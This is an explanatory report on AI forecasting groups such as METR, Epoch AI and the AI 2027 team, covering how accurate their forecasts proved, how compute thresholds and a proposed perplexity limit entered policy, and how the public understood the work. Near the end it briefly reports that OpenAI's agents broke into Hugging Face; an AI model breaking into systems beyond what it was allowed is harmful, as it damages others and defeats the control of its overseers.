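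Another possible explanation is that AI's research taste was better than the team had assumed. In the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, AI typically had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The relationship between capability and usefulness may also have changed. Lifland and colleagues inferred that each extra ECI point had recently begun to multiply the benefit to software research by more than before. A model with a constant relationship would miss this change, even if its ECI forecasts were perfect.

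Analysts also disagree about whether AI caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these explained why it lasted. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. If they are right, the AI-driven speed-up that the AI Futures team tried to explain may have been much smaller than 1.7-fold.

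The blogger Zvi argued in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasters should have made many of these updates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress all along. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he noted that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold about six weeks before METR's report. But Anthropic's report came after the team's August forecast, and even METR's researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration. Comparing Zvi's foresight with the team's would require a probability that he published before August.

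The team had one earlier warning in April, when Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI coding had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months and moved their dates earlier. They moved them earlier again in August and November. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have included it in their forecast. Three moves in the same direction could easily be chance, but they fit the view that the December model was too conservative from the start.

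### Naam's case that the charts run too fast

In the same month, Naam made the opposite criticism in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, arguing that the famous charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He used OpenAI and Google data on how often AI succeeded at the companies' own research tasks, sorted by length. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

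He compared these figures with the time horizons expected from the models' ECI scores. The expected horizons were roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its figure, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a task, and someone who knows the work well might be up to ten times faster. Naam recognises this and says METR and *AI 2027* did too. If the difference is tenfold, the remaining gap is between three- and fourfold. At a doubling time of four months, AI would close it in about eight months.

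Real tasks also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, such as unclear instructions or broken tools. These failures have a surprisingly large effect on an 80% horizon. Take the invented model from the explanation of METR's method, which had a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. If some of the tasks are impossible for anyone, its measured 80% horizon falls as follows:

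| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 48 minutes |
| 10% | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 10 minutes |
| 20% | none |

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures and reports that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But the table suggests that any 80% horizon for real work depends heavily on an estimate of how many tasks could never have succeeded.

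Naam's argument about growth is harder to answer. A fixed share of impossible tasks would shorten the measured horizon without slowing its growth, since it would still double whenever the true horizon did. Yet Naam found that growth at OpenAI from June to October 2026 was far slower than in the charts' forecasts. If this continues, AI will not catch up with those forecasts in eight months or at all.

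However, four months is a short period. METR's trends imply growth of 1.5- to 2.6-fold over that time, depending on the doubling time, and a change in the mix of tasks could hide much of it. Staff who learn to trust AI will probably give it harder work. A 15-minute task in October may then be harder than one in June, and success rates could stay flat while the model improves. The bias could also go the other way if staff give AI only the tasks they expect it to manage. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November releases, so figures from the two may not be comparable.

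The benchmark results in the comparison are uncertain too. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at a four-month doubling time.

Earlier evidence supports Naam's view that models do worse on real work than on tests, but gives less support to his view that the rates of improvement differ. On the messier half of METR's original tasks, no model at the time succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the headline result, since messier tasks are more like real work. METR had acknowledged that its tasks differ from real ones in several ways. As Witkin noted, none involves working with other agents, and few include penalties for mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues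 found that models were improving at a similar rate on the messy and the tidy tasks. The gap in performance was therefore already known, but a gap in the rate of improvement would be new, and the evidence for it so far is mainly a few months of data from one company.

In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) suggests why benchmark scores could rise faster than real progress. His variant of the AI Futures Model splits research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results hold up at large scale, which AI can practise because the results come back quickly. The other is knowing whether a measured gain has any real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures team assumes, the model predicts that TED-AI, the team's broader milestone, will arrive in June 2027. If the second skill improves at a sixth of that rate, the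 predicted date is February 2029. Nobody has measured the slower rate, so the later date depends on a guess.

### Errors in both directions

AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress as well as overestimated it, and some have done both. Lifland changed his median date for AGI from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, then moved his dates much earlier in response to the events of 2026.

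The best-known forecast that now looks too slow is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020. Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how soon developers would have it, which gave a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that she got the main assumptions impressively right but put AGI 20 years too late. But AGI as she defined it has not arrived, so this verdict compares an old forecast with newer ones, which may also be wrong.

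Checking a forecast's inputs is more reliable, because many of them can be compared with data long before the final date. In 2025, John Crox did this for Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model, using Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025, which the earlier forecasters did not have. Crox's report card is one of the few detailed outside assessments of a major AI forecast, although its accuracy depends on Epoch's estimates.

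The AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks numbered predictions by forecasters and company leaders, is a newer attempt at outside grading. Its news page, *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), links each item to an archived copy of its source, so readers can check the evidence even if the original changes. The site is less careful in matching news to forecasts. In November 2026, it listed a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis as bearing on a forecast that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, although a proof announced in late 2026 can't affect whether that forecast came true.

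Whether the forecasts were too high or too low seems to depend on what people were forecasting. On capability, as measured by benchmarks, the large panels were too low in 2022 and probably again in 2026, while *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred in 2025. On adoption, *AI 2027* was at first too high and later too low. The leading AI companies' revenue was 80% of the predicted level when the authors graded the forecast, but it later exceeded the prediction.

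Forecasts of AI's impact on research are the hardest to judge. At the end of 2025, the *AI 2027* team estimated that AI had sped up software engineers by only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, partly because the scenario had assumed too high a starting point. It was written before METR published its 2025 experiment, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI's acceleration of overall progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Coding speed and overall progress are different quantities, and a lot can change in less than a year, but a swing that large suggests that at least one of the measurements was badly off. If so, nobody yet knows how accurate the forecasts of impact were.

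## What influence have they had on governments and companies?

Governments and companies have used the groups' work without waiting to see how accurate it is. Influence here can mean four things: an official document cites a figure, an official gets a briefing or buys advice, lawmakers write a measure into a rule, or someone makes a different decision because of the work. Outsiders can check most citations and laws, and some contracts, but changed decisions are much harder to document because officials rarely record what they would have done otherwise.

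### Citations, briefings and paid advice

According to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, the US Congressional Budget Office discussed Epoch AI's study of whether companies could keep scaling up AI training until 2030, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American export controls, cited Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's examples of influence for 2025 include a Federal Reserve note on AI competition among advanced economies and the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI*. Such Federal Reserve notes present the views of staff and don't set policy.

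Epoch's list doesn't show how much either argument depended on its figures, which matters more than the citation itself. Suppose an energy forecaster cites an estimate of how much power a large training run uses. If she multiplies it by the number of runs she expects in 2030, doubling the estimate doubles that part of her forecast. If she only quotes it in her introduction to show that AI uses a lot of electricity, it still counts as a citation, but deleting it wouldn't change her results.

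Epoch also talks to officials directly. In 2025 it briefed congressional staff, the British government's AI directorate, and members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference. It did paid consultations for the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* page also lists consultations for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024/25 and more work for the EU AI Office in 2026. A government that pays for advice more than once presumably finds it useful. But Epoch lists these contracts without describing the advice, so outsiders can't tell what officials did with it.

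Some of these groups' influence comes through other organisations that use their work. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center told Epoch that he relied heavily on its database of computing clusters for a report on Germany's AI computing strategy, and that the report informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Those policymakers may have used Epoch's numbers without knowing their source.

### What the compute thresholds trigger

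Training compute is the clearest case of a measure that lawmakers have written into rules. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a compute threshold as a regulatory trigger, which picks out the models that might be dangerous enough to need reporting or testing. The European Union and the United States chose different thresholds:

| | EU AI Act | US executive order of 2023 |
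|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Main duties above it | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure | Tell the government about the model and share the results of safety tests |
| Status | Duties apply since August 2025 | Revoked in January 2025 |

The earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 100 days used about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold but only about a third of the US one. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, that run would cost $48 million, compared with about $14 million for a run at the EU threshold and $140 million for one at the US threshold. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that the lower threshold would apply to more companies than the EU expected.

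EU law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so could pose a risk to society as a whole. Crossing the threshold does not by itself make a model illegal or dangerous. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported in 2025 that developers would be able to contest such presumptions under guidance the Commission was planning. The EU AI Office can apply the same duties to a model that used less compute.

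Training compute is attractive mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Outsiders can also check it against the hardware without seeing the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) calls training compute the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release, but acknowledges that the relationship between compute and capabilities has weakened, partly because of reasoning models.

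### What a count of models did in one argument

The study by Erben and colleagues is also the best-documented case of Epoch's data being used in a policy argument. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, and one of the four was Sevilla, Epoch's director. Using Epoch's data, they forecast how many models in total would have passed 10^25 FLOP by each of three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates ranged from 25 models to 2,007.

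They used this forecast to argue that the regulator might not have enough staff to assess every model above the threshold. They also thought many of these models belonged to an older generation and probably posed no risk to society as a whole. They therefore recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The highest estimate in their forecast is 80 times the lowest, but even the lowest is more than 20. Their recommendation therefore depends more on that aim than on the exact count. Someone who wanted the EU to examine every model that could do serious harm might accept the same forecast and conclude that the EU AI Office should hire more people. Erben and colleagues recognised that science alone can't settle where the threshold belongs.

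Raising the threshold once would not solve the problem for long. The study estimated that the training compute of notable models grows four- to fivefold a year, fast enough to catch up with a tenfold increase in the threshold in 17 to 20 months. More efficient training methods create the opposite problem. Developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, so their models may fall below the threshold without being safer.

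The paper suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year. As an alternative, it considered setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would rise automatically as companies trained larger models. But companies could then affect the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A company that announced a run ten times larger than any before it would raise the threshold tenfold and exempt many smaller models from the rules.

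This case closely resembles Sevilla's example of an official who gets a compute threshold raised, because Epoch's data supported an argument addressed to the right regulator. But outside experts wrote the study and it does not represent the Commission's position, so its recommendation doesn't show that the Commission changed its mind.

It also fits poorly with Epoch's policy of not recommending policies. Epoch's *Funders* page uses this same situation to explain the policy. Epoch might point out that a compute threshold has to rise to keep its scope narrow, but it would not recommend raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues did recommend it, though their study notes that co-authors need not agree with every claim and that their employers do not necessarily endorse the study. An official who knows that Sevilla runs Epoch may well miss that distinction.

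### Did Epoch's data set the thresholds?

People sometimes credit Epoch's data with setting these thresholds, and it plausibly played some part. Epoch's founders published their dataset on training compute in 2022, so anyone drafting a threshold in 2023 had an obvious place to look. OpenAI had not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4, then the best-known advanced model, so officials who wanted a number needed an outside estimate. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold.

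However, the contacts that Epoch and the Joint Research Centre have documented came after both numbers were set. President Biden signed the American order in October 2023, and EU negotiators reached their final agreement that December. The Joint Research Centre began its technical study of the rules only after the agreement. Epoch lists its consultations for the centre in its report for 2024, along with the citation by the Bureau of Industry and Security and the discussion by the Congressional Budget Office.

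In a study published by the Commission's own scientific service, Erben, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that the EU threshold was "likely established" to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. They would have had little reason to write "likely" if they had known that Epoch's figures determined the threshold.

No publicly known model reached the American threshold when the order came out, so the drafters can't have chosen it by counting the models it would cover. They may still have used data on existing models to decide how far above them to set it.

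Both thresholds are also powers of ten, so precise data would have made little difference. An EU official who wanted a round number just below GPT-4's training compute would have picked 10^25 FLOP whether she thought the model had used 1.5 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^25. Even if she got her estimate from Epoch, a cruder one might have led her to the same threshold. Drafting papers that cite their data sources, or accounts from the negotiators, could show whether Epoch's work was used, but it would be harder to show that the threshold would have been different without it.

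### Officials who read *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed shortly before. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know and worried that China would continue if the United States stopped.

*AI 2027* reached one of the most powerful people in the American government within weeks, which few think-tank reports do. Evidence that it changed a decision is much harder to find. In July 2025 the administration published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*, although a race with China leads to catastrophe in the worse of the scenario's two endings. The plan did support research into understanding and controlling AI systems, which is presumably in line with *AI 2027*, but many other people had asked for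 that too. In November 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that President Trump had opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

*AI 2027* may also reach officials indirectly. CFG, a European think tank, wrote AI scenarios for policymakers and got informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. CFG relied on Epoch for its expectations about scaling. It also considered the possibility of an international agreement to restrict models above a certain level of compute, risk or capability.

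### How companies use the measures

Google DeepMind funded and co-wrote the research behind the ECI. Rohin Shah, a researcher there, told Epoch that the company's use of the method on its internal models "supports a wide variety of decision-making". The company was also trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, though he wasn't sure it would use the results. If such forecasts worked, a company could prepare safeguards before it trained a dangerous model.

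Shah's account is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, because he works at the company and says it continues to use the method. But he doesn't name a decision that the method changed. Google DeepMind also has plenty of statisticians and helped develop the method, so it might have built something similar without Epoch.

Some companies' safety policies include thresholds based on the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a threshold for AI that could cause two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. In April 2025, OpenAI set a threshold for AI that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The companies wrote these thresholds themselves, but applying them requires estimates of the past and current pace of progress, the kind analysis groups make.

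METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and a range that wide makes such a threshold hard to apply. If a company had promised to add safeguards once the pace of progress doubled, a manager who wanted to carry on could cite the low end, and a critic could cite the high end. A company that uses such a threshold needs to decide in advance how sure it must be before it acts.

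### OpenAI's proposal to limit development by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. He also proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, so the proposal isn't yet binding.

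OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in the test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives the figures in the first two columns below. OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code. The third column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

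| Model or ability | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: fluent conversation | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4: reliable step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 40% |
| Later models: sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics | below 0.80 | above 45% |
| Recent milestone: consistently solving long-standing open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |

Small improvements in prediction therefore came with very large gains in ability. But OpenAI matched the abilities to the scores after the fact, and nobody can yet predict from the chart what a model scoring 0.70 could do, so it is hard to choose a safe limit.

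Perplexity also misses a lot of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's improvements in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the initial stage. A limit based only on perplexity would not have stopped any of those improvements. Pachocki acknowledged this weakness, according to Mint's *Explained*, and it is presumably one reason he wanted other measurements too.

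The same chart weakens the case for compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues had warned that such thresholds would stop working if companies kept reusing their base models and improved them with additional training that used little compute, though in 2025 they saw no sign of this. OpenAI's figures suggest that it may already have been doing something similar. However, the additional training may have used a lot of compute, and some of the flat stretch may come from how OpenAI measured the models.

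Comparing scores between companies is harder still, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 200. If the first splits it into 250 tokens and the second into 200, the first scores 0.80 per token and the second 1.00. Dividing the error by the number of characters would remove this difference, but companies would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that the companies' scores are not directly comparable.

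Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless called perplexity a natural metric to track and limit. One of her colleagues thought it was much better than compute for this purpose, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity improves when a model learns more from the same amount of training compute. However, analysis groups can't get a model's perplexity score unless its developer publishes it or gives them access to the model's predictions.

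### What happens when obligations depend on a measure

Companies have an incentive to score well on benchmarks to attract customers. But if a high score brings legal duties or forces a company to stop training, the company has an incentive to score lower. Under a perplexity limit, for instance, a developer could leave out training data that resembles the official test to make its model look weaker than it is. Analysis groups have mostly had to check for scores that are too high, and would then have to check for scores that are too low as well.

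Developers can also exploit how the rule defines the computation it counts. A developer might use 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 0.3 × 10^25 to have an older model write its training data. The total is above the EU's 10^25 threshold, but the training run alone is below it. The EU law counts computation intended to improve a model's capabilities before release, which seems to include writing the data. But if the developer used the same data to train three such models, it could argue that each should count only a third of the computation used to write it, which would put each model exactly at the threshold instead of above it. Erben and colleagues expected every definition to encourage designs that technically comply but defeat the rule's purpose.

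Even an honest developer can't measure its compute exactly. Outsiders can estimate it from the hardware or from the model's size and the amount of training data, but the two estimates can differ by a factor of two when some of the information is missing. A model with an estimated 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.4 × 10^25. An error of that size hardly matters in a study of long-term trends, but here it determines whether the developer has to notify the Commission.

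Erben and colleagues recommended that developers report both estimates. They also suggested that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. To do this, regulators would need independent benchmark scores and compute estimates for many models, which Epoch already collects. An unusually good result wouldn't prove cheating, because the developer might have found a better way to train.

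## What has the public learned from them?

Most people probably come across these groups' findings in a news story or a shared chart and never open the original report. Each retelling leaves out some of what the researchers knew.

METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% range ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and most of the tasks came from software and research. A chart can show the estimate as a dot on a rising line, with a bar for the range, but it has little room to describe the tasks. A headline such as "AI can now do five hours of work" leaves out the range, the 50% success rate and the kinds of task. One of the original study's main authors wrote in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that they had no idea whether the model's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

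A survey's findings can lose as much in a single headline. PYMNTS reported AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers under the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The researchers put the chance at 50% by that year, but "could" fits almost any probability. The headline also leaves out the survey's much later date for the automation of all occupations, 2116. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a study of Swedish public opinion, cites that date.

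### How readers took *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year for superintelligence, but the team's median forecasts were already later. Many readers nevertheless took the scenario's title as the year the team expected it.

The authors made this an easy mistake. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when they began the first draft in January 2024, and he moved it to 2028 only two months before publication. According to a post on Astral Codex Ten at the launch, they kept the scenario in 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change".

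The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* has since explained why the team's median was later than its mode. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, and any of them would delay AI. Each is unlikely, so none belongs in the most likely story. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

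In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, that the team's dates had been later than 2027 from the start, and that his answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Several newspapers then reported that he had postponed the end of humanity. On 27 January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticised articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and elsewhere. Some had implied that the team was confident about 2027, some had compared the old mode with a new median, and others had attributed the dates on the team's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's settings by default.

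The medians had moved less than such comparisons suggest:

| | Median for AGI, April 2025 | Median for AGI, January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |

Anyone who compared the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's 2035 would have seen a delay of more than seven years, at least twice as long as the actual change in either Lifland's or Kokotajlo's forecast. Kokotajlo's change was also small compared with his earlier ones. By the team's reconstruction, his median was around 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by November 2020.

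The team accepted some of the blame, because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's and added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

An update followed in November 2026, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Some readers will probably take "after all" to mean that the team had originally predicted 2027. If the intelligence explosion does come in 2027, people who misread the scenario will seem to have been right.

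A reporter could now accurately write that Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, but not that they are confident of reaching the broader TED-AI milestone by then. Nine days after the update, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covered the new forecasts for the news site Defense One. The rest of its headline was "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The word "may" shows that the forecast is uncertain, but readers can't tell from the headline whether the chance is 5% or 60%, or that the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown.

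Zvi worried that some people were starting to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He thought a plan was bad if it needed more time than that or had no fallback in case the crucial events came later. Someone who remembers only the year 2027 is likely to plan without a fallback.

### What a 50% time horizon doesn't mean

A four-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can reliably do four-hour jobs, according to METR's post on the metric's limitations. The post notes that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes would be serious or hard to spot.

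Even the phrase "succeeds half the time" can mislead, because a model may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

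This pattern limits how much retrying can help. If every attempt were a coin toss, three attempts would produce at least one success 88% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, assuming even odds on the third of tasks with mixed results, the figure is 63%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails.

The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, so it is also a mistake to read it as the time an AI agent can work unattended. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than a person.

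The horizon also differs between kinds of work. By METR's estimates, it was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* found that many readers nevertheless mistakenly took METR's original paper to predict that within five years AI would do a month of almost any remote work.

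Doubling the time horizon also doesn't double how much work AI can take over. An AI agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. METR corrects most of these misunderstandings on the chart's web page, but people who see only a screenshot won't see the corrections.

### How many people saw the work

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and 166,000 watched one long interview with its authors. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that Epoch's short charts and commentaries drew nearly half a million website views and nearly 5,000 hours of reading that year. Related posts on Twitter appeared on people's screens over six million times.

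These figures measure exposure. Epoch's figures imply an average of about 36 seconds per view, enough time to take in one graph but hardly enough to read how Epoch made it. Some visitors surely read whole articles, while others left at once.

Time on a page doesn't measure understanding either. The journalists who mixed up the mode and the median had presumably spent longer on the forecasts than most visitors. A simple test would be to ask readers of *AI 2027* for the year by which its authors thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive. No published survey seems to have done this.

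### Do forecasts change people's minds?

Experiments are the best way to find out, because researchers can randomly choose who reads a forecast and compare them with people who don't. Very few experiments have used forecasts of AI progress. In the closest example, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They told three groups that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group got no date.

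Reading a forecast had little effect on when people expected automation to come. It did increase concern about unemployment caused by technology when the researchers combined the three groups. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) calls this increase modest but doesn't give a figure. Support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining didn't change. Forecasts with earlier dates generally had no more effect than those with later ones.

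Oddly, only the 2060 group became significantly more worried about losing jobs. The researchers suggested that a distant date may have seemed more credible. The result could also be due to chance, since they compared several groups on several questions.

The experiment could easily have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size on a yes-or-no question gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. People might also react differently now than in early 2024, when AI agents could do much less.

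A larger experiment did change views on policy, though it used political statements instead of dated forecasts. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read that AI and automation would destroy jobs, some that they would create jobs, and some a mixture of the two. Without any statement, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene. The results for those who read one were:

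| Statement | Change in share who wanted intervention | Change in share who mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |

The statements did not make people more active. The optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness to sign a petition by about three points, and only about 3% of the whole sample signed one.

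The results may differ partly because these statements also promised policies, such as protecting workers, while Menon and Zhang's readers got a date and had to work out for themselves what the government should do about it. But the studies also asked different questions, and Menon and Zhang could have missed an effect of 6.7 points in any one of their groups.

People may also respond more to forecasts about themselves. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers how likely people in their own occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. This changed the workers' preferred levels of taxation and government handouts.

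Another worry is that forecasts of catastrophe draw attention away from the harm AI does today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present-day effects or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe did not distract people from AI's immediate harms, which concerned them much more than the catastrophic risks did.

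Other studies surveyed the same people before and after showing them material about AI risk. In *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, 500 people's average estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they saw media about the danger. Some of that increase may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers expected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey around a talk at Harvard, has the further problem that its audience chose to attend. People who work in AI seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings about AI risk did not significantly change their views.

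Events may persuade people more than forecasts do. The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI on voters in two rounds (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). In the first, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July, and the effect was sizable. The rounds were weeks apart, though, and news coverage of the break-in may have changed people's minds before they heard the message.

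None of these experiments tested *AI 2027*, METR's chart or Epoch's graphs. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a 1,500-person trial registered in June, won't test them either, because it uses videos about economics.

### What opinion polls can't show

Polls find plenty of concern about AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that American voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation, and that concern outweighed excitement in every group of voters. But we can't tell from a poll how much of this concern comes from forecasts and how much from ChatGPT, layoffs or the Hugging Face break-in.

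Before *AI 2027* existed, Americans also expected advanced AI to arrive soon. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found in 2023 that the public's predicted dates were earlier than those from prediction markets and expert surveys. The survey did not define terms such as AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind. The Swedish study likewise reported that it was unclear how informed its 1,026 respondents' guesses were.

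A national poll would be unlikely to detect the effect of a forecast. If a fifth of the country reads one and it shifts their answers by 6.7 points, as the pessimistic statement did, the national figure would move by 1.3 points. The AI Policy Institute's poll has a margin of error of 4.2 points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about six points.

### Scenarios, charts, probabilities and medians

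Researchers don't seem to have tested which format leaves readers with the most accurate picture, but each has predictable strengths and weaknesses:

| Format | Conveys well | Tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | How one event could lead to another | How unlikely the full story is, and what else could happen |
| Chart | How fast something is changing | How little data may lie behind each point |
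| Probability | How sure the forecaster is | The reasons, and exactly what has to happen |
| Expert median | A group's central view | Disagreement, and the effect of the question's wording |

The vivid details that make a scenario memorable are the parts least likely to come true. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the team chose what it thought most likely on the big questions, then had to fill in details it knew were improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story.

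A chart can make sparse data look solid. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 fell. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A 50% horizon charted at 12 hours might therefore be just under eight.

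A probability avoids some of these problems if the event and date are precise. A word such as "likely" is a poor substitute because it could mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another.

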